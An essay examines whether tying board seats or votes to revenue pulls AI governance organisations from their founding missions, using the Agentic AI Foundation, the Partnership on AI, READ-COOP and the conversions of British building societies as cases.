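# Does tying influence to revenue pull AI governance organisations away from their founding values?

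## How money can carry votes, and what would count as drift

AI governance organisations set rules for artificial intelligence or promise to develop it for the public good. Some are industry consortia or research partnerships. Others are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders chose unusual legal structures to hold the business to a mission. These organisations often need large sums, and much of the money comes from the firms and investors whose conduct they hope to steer or restrain. Those funders may get a seat or a vote in return. Even without either, they may have leverage because the organisation cannot carry on without them. Revenue-tied influence means the seats, votes or leverage that people or firms hold because they pay an organisation or earn its revenue. The question is whether this influence leads to mission drift, a lasting move away from the organisation's stated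 founding purpose.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit living on donations. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, OpenAI's founders came to think that they could not compete without far more capital, so they set up for-profit subsidiaries and sold equity in them. Microsoft alone committed $10 billion in early 2023. Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, call the slide from social mission to financial self-interest a "time-tested habit" of corporations. That may be true, but AI organisations are too young to settle the matter, so most of the long-run evidence comes from customer-owned lenders, stock exchanges, payment networks and organisations that run on blockchains.

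### Five ties between payment and influence

The mildest way to tie votes to revenue is to give each paying customer one vote, however much they pay. British building societies, which take in savings and lend to house buyers, are mutuals, meaning that they belong to their customers or members and have no outside shareholders. *Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) describes how each of their depositors had one vote, however large the deposit.

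A consortium may instead sell board seats through membership dues. Members choose a tier, and the top tier includes a seat. Influence then rises in steps, so a firm paying slightly less than the top rate may have no seat of its own.

Votes can also rise in proportion to use or fees. Farm marketing cooperatives commonly allot both votes and earnings by the value of the crops each member delivers, as Hansmann (2006) notes in *Ownership and Organizational Form*. An ordinary company allots them by the money each shareholder invests, which is why he describes it as a cooperative of capital. Some bodies with proportional votes add a vote cap, which limits the votes one holder may cast, however much it owns or pays.

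Tradable tokens weaken the link between using a service and governing it. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose rules and votes run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Its governance tokens usually carry one vote each, and owners can assign their votes to a delegate, a person or firm that votes on their behalf. *How Decentralized Is the Governance of Blockchain-Based Finance?* (Jensen, von Wachter and Ross, 2021) shows who received the first tokens of Compound, a lending service. About 42 per cent went to rewards for users, 26 per cent to founders and staff, 24 per cent to investors and advisers, and the rest to a treasury. The tokens then trade freely, so anyone with money can buy votes without having used the service. People can even borrow tokens and vote with them within a single transaction.

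Leverage without votes is harder to see. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* introduces the word "superstakeholders" for staff and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits and provide something the company cannot replace, such as scarce skills or computing power. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, neither the staff nor Microsoft could vote to overrule it. The staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* argues more generally that heavy dependence on one provider of resources can cause drift, though it relies on theory and earlier studies rather than new data.

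The public benefit corporation is a legal form that aims to give directors some room to resist such pressure. It is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and, in Delaware, with the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The duty is loose, because courts generally defer to the directors' judgement and only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce it. The law therefore protects directors who want to put the mission ahead of profit, but the people whom the mission is meant to benefit cannot make them do so.

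### Who owns a firm, and what owners want

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, developed the theory of ownership that is most useful for distinguishing these ties. He defines an owner as someone who has the right both to control the firm and to take its net earnings. Although almost anyone could hold these rights in principle, the owners are nearly always one group of the firm's patrons, meaning the people who sell to it, buy from it, work for it or lend it capital.

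Which group ends up as owner depends, he argues, on two kinds of cost. People who deal with a firm without owning it risk exploitation, because it may have market power over them, or lock them in, or know more than they do. Owning it removes the firm's motive to exploit them, but ownership has costs of its own: bearing risk, supervising managers and reaching decisions together. The efficient owner is the group j with the lowest total of

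Oⱼ + Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ

where Oⱼ is the cost of ownership by group j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of dealing with patron group i when group j owns the firm. Early in the twentieth century, for example, American farmers could not check what was in a bag of fertiliser, and investor-owned sellers took advantage. Farmers formed cooperatives to make their own. Once quality became easy to verify, partly because of federal disclosure rules, the investor-owned firms won the market back.

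Of the problems with shared ownership, joint decision-making matters most here. Majority votes reflect what the median owner wants, which may be quite different from what owners want on average, and members who are better informed or control the agenda can sway the result. Hansmann finds that firms with many owners work hard to keep those owners alike. Farm cooperatives often handle a single crop, even though diversifying would be safer. Some leading law firms once divided profits strictly by age, apparently just to avoid arguments. *When Should Control Be Shared?* accepts that diverse owners tend towards deadlock, but denies that this explains why a single group usually owns the whole firm. The point on which they agree is enough for studying drift.

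Hansmann was explaining efficiency, and mission hardly enters into it. Still, two routes to drift follow from his account.

Owners can come to prefer cash to the mission. They have a claim on the earnings, and if the law lets them convert the organisation and share out its reserves, they can choose a payment now over a purpose that partly serves other people or later members. Demutualisation is the conversion of a mutual or member-owned body into a company with shareholders, and the windfall is the cash or shares its members receive. Shared interests don't prevent this, because members who all want the windfall will quickly agree to convert, as many British building society customers did in the 1990s.

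In the other route, large payers outvote the rest. This requires votes that grow with payment and large payers who want something different from the other members. AI bodies can easily meet the second condition. If a body exists partly to restrain the biggest developers, and those developers pay most of its bills, their interests differ from those of the smaller members by design.

A safeguard against one route may not block the other. One vote per customer stops a large payer from dominating, but members can still sell the organisation. A nonprofit has no owners in Hansmann's sense, because the law forbids it to distribute earnings to those who control it. They therefore can't gain a windfall from a sale, but the largest payers can still gain influence over a nonprofit that allocates board seats according to dues. Neither rule protects against a supplier who can threaten to switch off the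 servers.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* starts from the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who describe a related process in listed companies. A bidder offers a premium for the shares because it plans to raise profits by dropping a costly social commitment. Each small shareholder knows that one holding will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Boards anticipate such bids and drop the commitment themselves to keep control. The argument applies only partly to mutuals, because a shareholder who refuses to sell gives up the premium, whereas a member who votes against conversion still gets the windfall if the others vote for it. A large majority for conversion is therefore fairly good evidence of what members wanted.

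*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of organisations without owners, arguing that a shared purpose can replace shareholder control by aligning employees with the organisation and keeping managers honest. This seems plausible for a charity, but it is less reassuring at an AI company whose staff hold equity that may make them rich.

### Four tests for drift

People disagree about what counts as drift. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define it as a perceived discontinuity between what an organisation does and how outsiders picture it, and add that such a shift can be healthy adaptation. Because this definition rests on perception, a good publicity campaign could end the drift without changing anything else. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, in *Anchors Aweigh?* (2020), reply that many organisations have several missions at once, which leaves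 no fixed point to measure from. A nanotechnology start-up that spends more on research might be neglecting its products or investing in them. The same ambiguity applies to an AI company that promises both to build powerful systems and to keep them safe. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz also note that earlier work treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect.

Four observable tests avoid much of this difficulty, and they work for a building society as well as for an AI company:

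- Did the founding documents change? The online marketplace Etsy, for instance, gave up its path to public benefit status under pressure from investors, according to *Shared Code*. A new text can also be a repair. Facebook rewrote its mission statement after criticism that it had strayed.
- Did the membership of the board change, so that people chosen for the mission gave way to people chosen by or for the payers?
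- Did spending change? In microfinance, which lends small sums to the poor, researchers watch the average loan, because larger loans suggest a move towards richer clients. The sign is imperfect, since clients who prosper also borrow more.
- Did the organisation face a decision in which keeping to the mission would have cost money, and what did it do?

The test of a costly decision is the most informative because it shows how much money an organisation will give up for its mission. It is also the least often available, since an organisation may go years without facing such a choice. Until it does, clean results on the other three tests may only mean that nobody has had a reason to pressure the organisation.

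### What else could explain a change

Organisations can also drift when the people who fund them have no say. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, in a paper whose abstract LexBlog reproduced, examine arrangements where self-appointed guardians decide how much of the investors' profit to give up for a mission. They found only one precedent for what OpenAI and Anthropic have done, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when it was a subsidiary of Unilever. In their judgement, the guardians there harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. So if a body that ties influence to revenue drifts, that alone is weak evidence that the tie caused the drift. It would be more useful to compare the body with similar ones that lack the tie, or with itself before and after a change in its voting rules.

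Competition is a common rival explanation. Stockbrokers used to own the exchanges on which they traded, and Hansmann attributes the sale of many exchanges to new trading technology, which weakened the market power that had made ownership worthwhile. On that reading, the brokers lost their reason to be owners, much as the fertiliser cooperatives lost theirs. Managers' self-interest is another possible explanation. Cook and colleagues set out two accounts of the building society conversions. In the first, a modern form replaced an outdated one. In the second, which they favour, a change in the law in 1986 let managers seeking higher pay, and people who had joined for the windfall, break up a form that worked. Both accounts are consistent with members voting to convert, so choosing between them requires evidence on prices, pay and later performance.

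Failed and dormant organisations are largely missing from samples like the one in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026). The study started with 7,864 organisations listed on the governance platform Tally, of which only 3,234 had ever recorded a proposal. Removing test projects, duplicates and organisations whose token could not be matched to a price record left 54, and only 25 of those had completed a vote in the previous year. The missing organisations may be the ones where money did the most damage, or where there was never any money to fight over. Nor does a nonprofit's long survival show that the form works well. Hansmann points out that a nonprofit can continue indefinitely while earning nothing on its capital, and that its managers gain nothing by selling it.

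### Measuring how concentrated votes are

When influence takes the form of votes, three measures describe how evenly members share it. Suppose five members pay 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of an organisation's revenue and hold votes in the same proportions.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together hold more than half of the votes. Here the coefficient is 2, because the two largest payers together hold 65 per cent of the votes and neither has a majority alone.

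The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all voters hold equal shares towards 1 when one voter holds everything. Jensen and colleagues' formula ranks the n holdings from smallest to largest, multiplies the holding at rank i by (2i − n − 1), adds up the results, and divides by n times the total holdings. Here that gives (−32 − 24 + 0 + 50 + 160) / 500, or 0.31.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared vote shares, and reaches 1 when a single voter holds all the votes. Here it is 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0144 + 0.0064, or about 0.27.

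| Voting rule | Nakamoto coefficient | Gini coefficient | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to revenue | 2 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| The same, with a 20 per cent cap and the excess cancelled | 2 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| One member, one vote | 3 | 0 | 0.20 |

Even with the cap, the two largest payers together hold a majority. The cap cuts them to 20 votes each, but cancelling their excess votes also shrinks the total from 100 to 75. Together they hold 40 of the 75, and each has almost 27 per cent. If the rules instead required more than half of the original 100 votes, the pair would need a third member. A cap also works only if the organisation knows who its members are. The largest payer could split its payments between two subsidiaries, each at the ceiling, and get all 40 of its votes back. This is easy on a blockchain, because one person can hold many addresses.

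Published figures need some care because studies set the coefficient's threshold differently. Madhwal and colleagues count the voters needed to reach half of the votes, and Jensen and colleagues use 51 per cent. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026), a study of blockchains that rely on pledged tokens, uses one-third as its main threshold. At that threshold, the largest payer in the example would be enough alone, and the coefficient would fall to 1. The Gini coefficient does not account for how few voters there are, so two members with equal votes score 0, which means perfect equality.

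Concentrated voting power does not prove capture. Madhwal and colleagues found that the largest delegate held a median of about 42 per cent of delegated votes across 52 DAOs, but they caution that such figures do not show that anyone coordinated or took control. An even spread of votes does not rule it out either. A board of five directors with one vote each has a Nakamoto coefficient of 3, a Gini coefficient of 0 and a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.20, the best possible scores for five voters, even if a single cloud supplier could shut the organisation down.

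## Three member-funded AI bodies: the Agentic AI Foundation, the Partnership on AI and READ-COOP

The Agentic AI Foundation maintains shared standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. It is a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. It publishes the price of a seat on its board, so it is easier to see what members get for their money than at most AI bodies. The Partnership on AI also takes money from large AI companies but does not sell board seats. READ-COOP, a European cooperative, lets customers of its AI service become owners.

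### What a board seat costs

Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed an open-source agent called goose. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. Developers were already downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog.

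The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page lists four tiers. The prices below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Price | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat; limited to eight members, with no places left |
| Gold | $200,000 | A share in electing one representative |
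| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None listed |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None, and no votes |

The founding announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They filled the tier on the first day, so no later arrival could buy a guaranteed board seat. The chair, David Nalley, works for AWS, and the treasurer works for Google. In July 2026 the foundation's *Governing Board* page listed a Shopify executive as the Gold members' representative, but nobody from Block.

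Votes on this board are not proportional to what members pay. By February 2026 the foundation had 36 Gold members, 18 from launch and 18 that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that month. At list prices they would pay a total of $7.2 million, against $2.8 million from the eight Platinum members. Yet the Gold members share one seat, while the Platinum members have eight. A Platinum member therefore gets about 20 times as much board representation per dollar. The eight paid partly for a seat and partly for the advantage of having joined first.

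The limit of one seat per Platinum member works like a vote cap. With all nine seats filled and one vote each, any majority needs five companies, several of which compete fiercely. This protects the foundation against one dominant payer, but leaves the other members exposed to the eight Platinum members, who could agree among themselves and outvote the Gold representative every time.

The Agentic AI Foundation has softened its description of what Platinum members receive. At the launch, The Stack quoted a promise of "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The current list of benefits offers "direct input" on strategy, project approvals and policy, but leaves out the budget. Platinum members still have a guaranteed board seat, and the board still sets the budget, so only the sales copy appears to have changed.

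### Neutrality and openness are the values to judge it by

The Agentic AI Foundation never promised safety, so it should not be held to that promise just because it deals with AI. Its founding announcement describes "a neutral, open foundation" meant to ensure that AI agents develop transparently and collaboratively. Its home page adds standardisation and gives the aim as "to advance the public interest in agentic AI innovation". Anthropic also used the phrase "in the public interest" when it donated MCP.

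Neutral here means no single company controls the standards, and open means anyone can read, use and help to change them. A board of rival technology companies can meet both conditions. The foundation would drift from its stated purpose if it began to favour one company's products or stopped making decisions in public. Adopting a risky but open standard would not be drift, though critics could fairly object to it.

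The public interest is a looser standard, and the people who might speak for it have little formal power. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, joined as a Silver member in February 2026, which gave it access to working groups but no board seat. The Gates Foundation later joined at the Gold level. A charity can therefore help elect a director if it can pay $200,000, but universities on the free tier have no say.

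### The line between the board and the maintainers

The foundation's main safeguard is to separate money from technical decisions. When Anthropic donated MCP, MCP's maintainers said that the governing board would decide on strategic investments, budgets, which members to recruit and which new projects to admit. Each project would keep "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily operations. The Linux Foundation would provide a legal home and infrastructure but would not dictate the protocol's design.

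Paying members have the most control when the foundation decides which projects to admit. Nalley reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member. The committee sets the entry requirements and reviews proposals, and its meetings are recorded and open to observers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation guide for applicants, a proposal needs votes from more than half of the committee's members, then final approval from the governing board. The same eight companies therefore dominate both stages. However, the guide allows owners to contribute projects without joining the foundation, and contributing a project does not earn them a board seat.

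Once a project joins the foundation, it operates under its own rules. The Model Context Protocol's rules give governance roles to individuals and reserve none for companies, so a maintainer who changes employer keeps the role. According to the protocol's documentation, one reason for this choice in the proposal behind the rules was to prevent "capture by any single organization". A core group of about eight people votes on changes to the specification. Its lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the other core maintainers.

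Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's original leads, announced on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in April 2026 that Den Delimarsky would join him. At least one other core maintainer, Paul Carleton, is also at Anthropic. Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI employ one each, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) and the project's announcements. OpenAI's Nick Cooper also sits on the foundation's governing board, so the separation between the board and the maintainers does not prevent one person from serving as both.

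Changing MCP's governance would be hard without the support of Anthropic's staff. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it. The group has eight members, so an amendment needs six votes, and the three members from Anthropic could block it together. The lead maintainers could also replace core maintainers who opposed them. Soria Parra wrote the amendment rule in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (2025), four days before the foundation's launch. In it, he rejects open elections for new leaders as slow and potentially disruptive.

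Anthropic has this power because it invented the protocol and employs some of the people who know it best, and because the donation left the maintainers' structure unchanged. The power did not come with the Platinum fee, since the other seven Platinum members paid the same amount and did not get it. It is closer to the leverage of a supplier whose skills are difficult to replace. No one has shown that Anthropic tells its maintainers how to vote, but its employees have the final say despite a rule against company seats.

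Two things limit that power. Amendments to MCP's governance also need approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that legally houses the protocol, and the licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop a rival version. Leaving would be expensive once thousands of products rely on the original, but the threat of leaving gives other companies some bargaining power.

The board has no stated power to reverse a maintainer's decision about MCP, but it can decide which competing standards to admit alongside MCP and which projects to fund. Its control over MCP's funding is limited because Anthropic has promised to keep investing in the protocol and maintaining its core infrastructure.

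### Few decisions have tested the line

No dispute between the board and a project's maintainers appears to have become public. The closest thing to a test of neutrality came in January 2026, when MCP gained an extension that lets tools display interactive forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, drawing on OpenAI's existing software and a community project, and both companies' chatbots adopted it. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI had adopted MCP before the foundation existed, but the result is what one would expect from a neutral standard. Cooperating also required little sacrifice, since both companies gained from a common format.

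The record of admissions is harder to interpret. Four additions in October 2026 brought the foundation's portfolio to ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). At least five of the ten came from Platinum members: the three founding projects, Google's Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents, and OpenAI's Open Responses. Open Responses sets a common format for exchanging requests and replies with different companies' models, and its *Technical Charter* (2026) states that the specification builds on OpenAI's interface. That could help OpenAI, because its rivals would be adapting to its design, but the common format could equally help customers switch away from OpenAI. Large developers also have more projects to contribute, so their share of the portfolio does not prove favouritism. A list of rejected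 applications, with the committee's reasons, would be better evidence.

In September 2026 the board and the Technical Committee loosened the entry requirements for new projects. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer and formerly Block's head of open source, gives the reasons in *Catch Them Early* (2026). He writes that the old rules required wide use in production, which kept out young projects and meant the foundation "only ever admits work that has already won". To enter the new Sandbox level, a project needs a working implementation, a named maintainer, and either some outside interest or a credible case for it. Sandbox projects receive no funding or marketing. They have 12 months to apply for the next level, which requires use by two unaffiliated organisations and contributions from at least two.

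This did change the rules, but it probably serves openness, since small developers benefit most from lower requirements. It also carries some risk to neutrality, because one of Surtani's examples of a suitable candidate is a project whose founding company still writes most of the code. Such a company could advertise the foundation's name while keeping control. The deadline is meant to prevent that. Surtani promises to publish yearly counts of projects accepted, promoted and archived, and invites criticism if the archive is still empty after two years.

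A standard can also favour one company without any vote going its way. Asimov's Addendum's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* quotes a TechCrunch report in which Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, discusses the chance that one company's tools become the default because they ship fastest. He says that in open source "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". That may often be true, but a company that employs a protocol's lead maintainers will know early which changes are coming, which can help it ship first.

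### The Linux Foundation's change of 2016

The Linux Foundation, the Agentic AI Foundation's parent, let individuals who paid $99 a year elect two members of its board until January 2016. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, reported that month that it had amended its by-laws to remove this right. By his account, Platinum members paying $500,000 a year chose ten directors, Gold members three and Silver members one. The two directors elected by individuals were too few to outvote the companies' directors, but they put people on the board whom no company had picked.

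Garrett pointed out that the rule change came soon after Karen Sandler, head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, said she would stand for one of the seats. Her organisation was funding a lawsuit that accused VMware, a corporate member of the Linux Foundation, of breaking the terms of Linux's licence. Critics suspected that the foundation had changed the rules to keep her out.

Zemlin replied that the directors were the same and that the balance between corporate and community directors had not changed. He said that only the method of choosing community directors was different, and that the new method matched the practice of other leading organisations. He added that the board could continue to recruit people from the community.

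Both accounts fit the timing, but neither establishes the motive. The rule change ended supporters' ability to put someone on the board whom the existing directors did not want. This meets the test of a change in who selects the board, but not the test of a costly decision, because the episode does not show what the corporate members would have lost by letting Sandler stand. It also suggests that a member-funded body is likely to reduce the representation of its smallest payers first. Their seats depended on a by-law that the board could drop, while the corporate members kept every seat that their dues had bought.

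The Agentic AI Foundation's board has no director elected by individual developers. The foundation began without any such seats, so it cannot lose them.

### The Partnership on AI takes gifts from companies

Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. They wanted it to develop good practice, improve public understanding of AI and provide a place for open discussion. The founding companies supplied money and research staff, but promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. The Partnership treats company money as gifts that donors cannot earmark.

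These rules block some direct forms of influence. A company can't earmark its gift for a particular report and set the report's terms, or double its gift to get a second director. But it can still give less next year, or leave. If a body depends on a handful of companies for much of its income, its staff will know this without anyone having to make a threat.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role there was shrinking and said it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. The two organisations also disagreed about facial recognition, which Access Now wanted banned for mass surveillance.

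The resignation is mixed evidence of drift. A shrinking role for civil society would be a move away from the equal partnership the founders promised. The complaint about the companies' behaviour is weaker evidence, because the Partnership never had the power to make its members do anything. It may have been weak from the start, and would have been equally weak if charities had paid all its bills. The case is most useful as a warning that an organisation can draw half its board from outside industry and still have little effect on the companies it was set up to influence.

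### READ-COOP makes customers into owners

READ-COOP runs Transkribus, a service that uses AI to turn handwritten and printed historical documents into searchable text. Researchers built Transkribus with European Union grants, and in 2019 they and their partner institutions formed READ-COOP as a cooperative in Austria to keep the service going. Archives, libraries, universities and individuals can become members by buying shares. READ-COOP does not set rules for AI companies, but it is relevant because the people who pay for its AI service can also govern it, much as depositors governed a building society.

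READ-COOP is a European Cooperative Society, a legal form that the EU created in Council Regulation 1435/2003. Under the regulation, each member has one vote, however many shares it owns. Where national law allows, a cooperative may give extra votes to members who use it more, but no member may have more than five votes or 30 per cent of the total, whichever is lower. Investors who don't use the service may together hold no more than a quarter of the votes. A national archive with a large scanning budget therefore cannot use its spending to outvote hundreds of smaller members.

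The regulation also makes a sale less tempting. If such a cooperative closes, what remains after debts must go to a disinterested purpose, such as another cooperative, unless national law lets the cooperative set a different rule in its statutes. This resembles an asset lock, a legal rule that stops members from sharing out the reserves, but the exception makes it weaker than an absolute ban.

Price is the most likely source of conflict with READ-COOP's mission. Transkribus was free while grants paid for it, but in 2020 READ-COOP began to charge for automatic text recognition. Any charge can make a large collection too expensive for a small archive or an amateur historian to process. But the grants had ended and the computers still cost money, so the change is poor evidence that paying members pulled the cooperative away from its purpose. How READ-COOP used a surplus would be better evidence,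 because its members could lower the price for everyone or keep the benefit for themselves through discounts and new features that suit large institutions.

### What a few years can reveal

The records of such young organisations show who holds formal power and who fills the posts, but so far contain few decisions in which anyone had much to lose. A good test for the Agentic AI Foundation would be a change to MCP that most developers favoured but that could lose Anthropic sales by making it much easier for customers to leave its products. Another test will come when a Platinum member gives up its place and the board has to decide who may buy it. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members but was less than a year old, whereas many British building societies were more than a century old when their members voted to convert them.

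## British building societies whose customers voted to convert them

The first building societies were savings clubs whose members paid in regularly, built houses together and drew lots for them. Each club closed once every member had a home. From 1845, permanent societies also took money from people who only wanted somewhere safe to save, so that the societies could keep lending to new borrowers. According to Cook and colleagues, the law limited building societies until 1986 to raising money from members and lending it to members on the security of property. Mergers cut their number from more than 2,200 in 1900 to 130 in 1988, but those that remained were large.

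Savers and borrowers were both members with one vote each. The conversions are therefore evidence of what customers do with an organisation they control once the law lets them sell it, but not of what happens when customers who pay more get more votes.

For more than a century, members could not in practice sell their building society. A healthy society could be dissolved only if three-quarters of its members, holding at least two-thirds of the shares, signed a document agreeing to it. Reserves passed from one generation of members to the next, and nobody could cash them in. A Bank of England paper, *A model of building society interest rate setting*, explains that societies did not aim to maximise profit. They kept interest rates steady, as a compromise between savers who wanted high rates and borrowers who wanted low ones. Their trade association also recommended rates to all societies,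 and this cartel stifled competition.

### What the 1986 Act changed

When banks moved into mortgages in the early 1980s, the societies asked Parliament for wider powers. The *Building Societies Act 1986* let them offer services such as personal loans and current accounts. Its section *Transfer of business to commercial company* also let a society transfer its whole business to an existing company or to one it had set up for the purpose.

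To convert, a society needed the approval of a simple majority of the borrowers who voted and three-quarters of the savers who voted, and then the regulator's confirmation. For a transfer to a newly formed company, at least 20 per cent of eligible savers also had to vote, a rule that Parliament later changed. These requirements looked strict, and observers at the time expected at most a handful of conversions.

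Parliament also tried to deter people from joining just for the payout. One clause reserved certain priority rights to shares for people who had been members for at least two years. Abbey National, then the second-largest society, wanted to give free shares to all its members and brought a test case. In January 1989 the judge called the clause "very obscure" and read it narrowly. He held that a society could offer shares to newer members ahead of the general public, as long as it did not put them ahead of anyone else offered shares under the transfer document.

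In 1996, after two more court cases, borrowers and savers of under two years' standing could receive shares but not cash, as The Lawyer's *Investors cash in on demutualisation fever* explained. The distinction gave little protection, because members could sell their shares as soon as trading began.

### Why members took the money

Suppose a society has one million members, each with £10,000 in savings, and reserves of £1 billion. If it converts and shares out the value of the reserves equally, each member gets £1,000. If it stays mutual, it can pay an interest rate 0.4 percentage points better than a bank's, which is worth £40 a year to each member. A member would need to stay for 25 years to collect £1,000 that way.

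Both offers are funded from the society's reserves. The better rate costs the society £40 million a year, which is a 4 per cent return on those reserves. A mutual can pass that return on to its customers because it has no shareholders, but after conversion the return belongs to shareholders. For someone who will keep £10,000 in the society for ever and discounts future money at 4 per cent a year, the two offers are worth the same, because an extra £40 a year in interest is worth £1,000 today (£40 divided by 0.04). Anyone who expects to leave sooner does better out of conversion. For example, a saver who plans to close the account in five years gives up £200 in interest to gain £1,000.

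Members with small accounts gain even more from conversion. The better rate is worth 40 pence a year to a member with £100 in the society, who has the same vote and, in this example, the same windfall as everyone else. Borrowers have more to lose. A rate 0.4 points lower on a £50,000 mortgage saves £200 a year, so after five years the borrower would have been better off if the society had not converted. In 1999 the House of Commons Treasury Committee similarly reported that conversion typically left a mortgage payer worse off after about four years. Future customers lose the better rate, receive no windfall and have no vote.

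Many people opened accounts in the hope of a payout when a society converted. Newspapers called them carpetbaggers, and Warner (2008), in *Once there were building societies*, describes them spending half a day walking along the high street and opening an account at every society they passed. Many put in only the £100 minimum, and some made tens of thousands of pounds. Long-standing members were hardly more reluctant to see their societies convert. A senior manager at the Halifax, the largest society, said before its conversion that most of the arguments were "fairly arcane" to members and that only the release of value would convince them.

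### From Abbey National to Bradford & Bingley

Abbey National's members voted to convert on 11 April 1989. Brading's *Building societies* examined the vote's implications for other mutuals soon afterwards. No other society followed for six years, but nine left the sector between 1995 and 2000, five of them in 1997. Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell calculate in *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies* that ten of the fifteen largest societies converted, taking about 80 per cent of the sector's assets with them. None of the ten survives as an independent firm. The table draws mainly on the history in *An Analysis of the Relative Performance of UK Banks and Building Societies* (Casu, 2015).

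| Society | How it left the sector | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | Floated on the stock market, 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | Lloyds bought it, 1995 | Its branches went to TSB in 2013 |
| National & Provincial | Abbey National bought it, 1996 | Became part of Santander with Abbey National |
| Alliance & Leicester | Floated, 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
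| Halifax | Floated, 1997 | Merged into HBOS in 2001; Lloyds took over HBOS in 2009 |
| Woolwich | Floated, 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | Bank of Ireland bought it, 1997 | Its branches and accounts went to a mutual, Britannia, in 2005 |
| Northern Rock | Floated, 1997 | The government nationalised it in 2008 |
| Birmingham Midshires | Halifax bought it, 1999 | Became part of Lloyds with HBOS |
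| Bradford & Bingley | Floated, 2000 | The government nationalised it in 2008; Santander bought the savings business and branches |

Boards started almost all of these conversions, with Bradford & Bingley the exception. In April 1999 its members voted 62 per cent in favour of conversion, against the board's advice, although 60 per cent of the borrowers who voted wanted to stay mutual. The result fell short of the legal threshold, but the board decided to begin conversion anyway. Supporters had expected an average payout of about £2,000, but the average member's 250 shares were worth £610 at the end of their first day of trading in December 2000.

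### What the boards wanted

In *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, Stephens (2001) did case studies of every society that had converted. He rejects the idea that mutual ownership had become redundant. In his view, changes in the mortgage industry forced a conversion only where a large company took over a small mutual. Elsewhere he found four main reasons: some boards wanted to keep full independence, some wanted to keep control of their operations within a larger group, some planned to grow by buying other firms, and at one society the members revolted. Other societies faced the same market and stayed mutual, so competition alone cannot explain which ones converted.

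Senior managers also gained personally. When Lloyds bought Cheltenham & Gloucester, the chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary. One Bradford & Bingley director's pay rose from £87,698 in 1999 to £221,530 in 2000, according to an anti-conversion campaigner quoted by Cook and colleagues. An earlier study by Shiwakoti and two other researchers found large rises in directors' pay after conversions, and concluded that the prospect of such rises was a major reason for converting. Klimecki and Willmott (2009) point out in *From demutualisation to meltdown* that accountants, lawyers and investment bankers also earned fees from each deal.

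These motives are difficult to separate from the ones Stephens found. The 1986 Act protected a newly converted society from hostile takeover for five years. Boards that valued independence would have wanted that protection, and so would boards whose members wanted to keep their jobs at higher pay.

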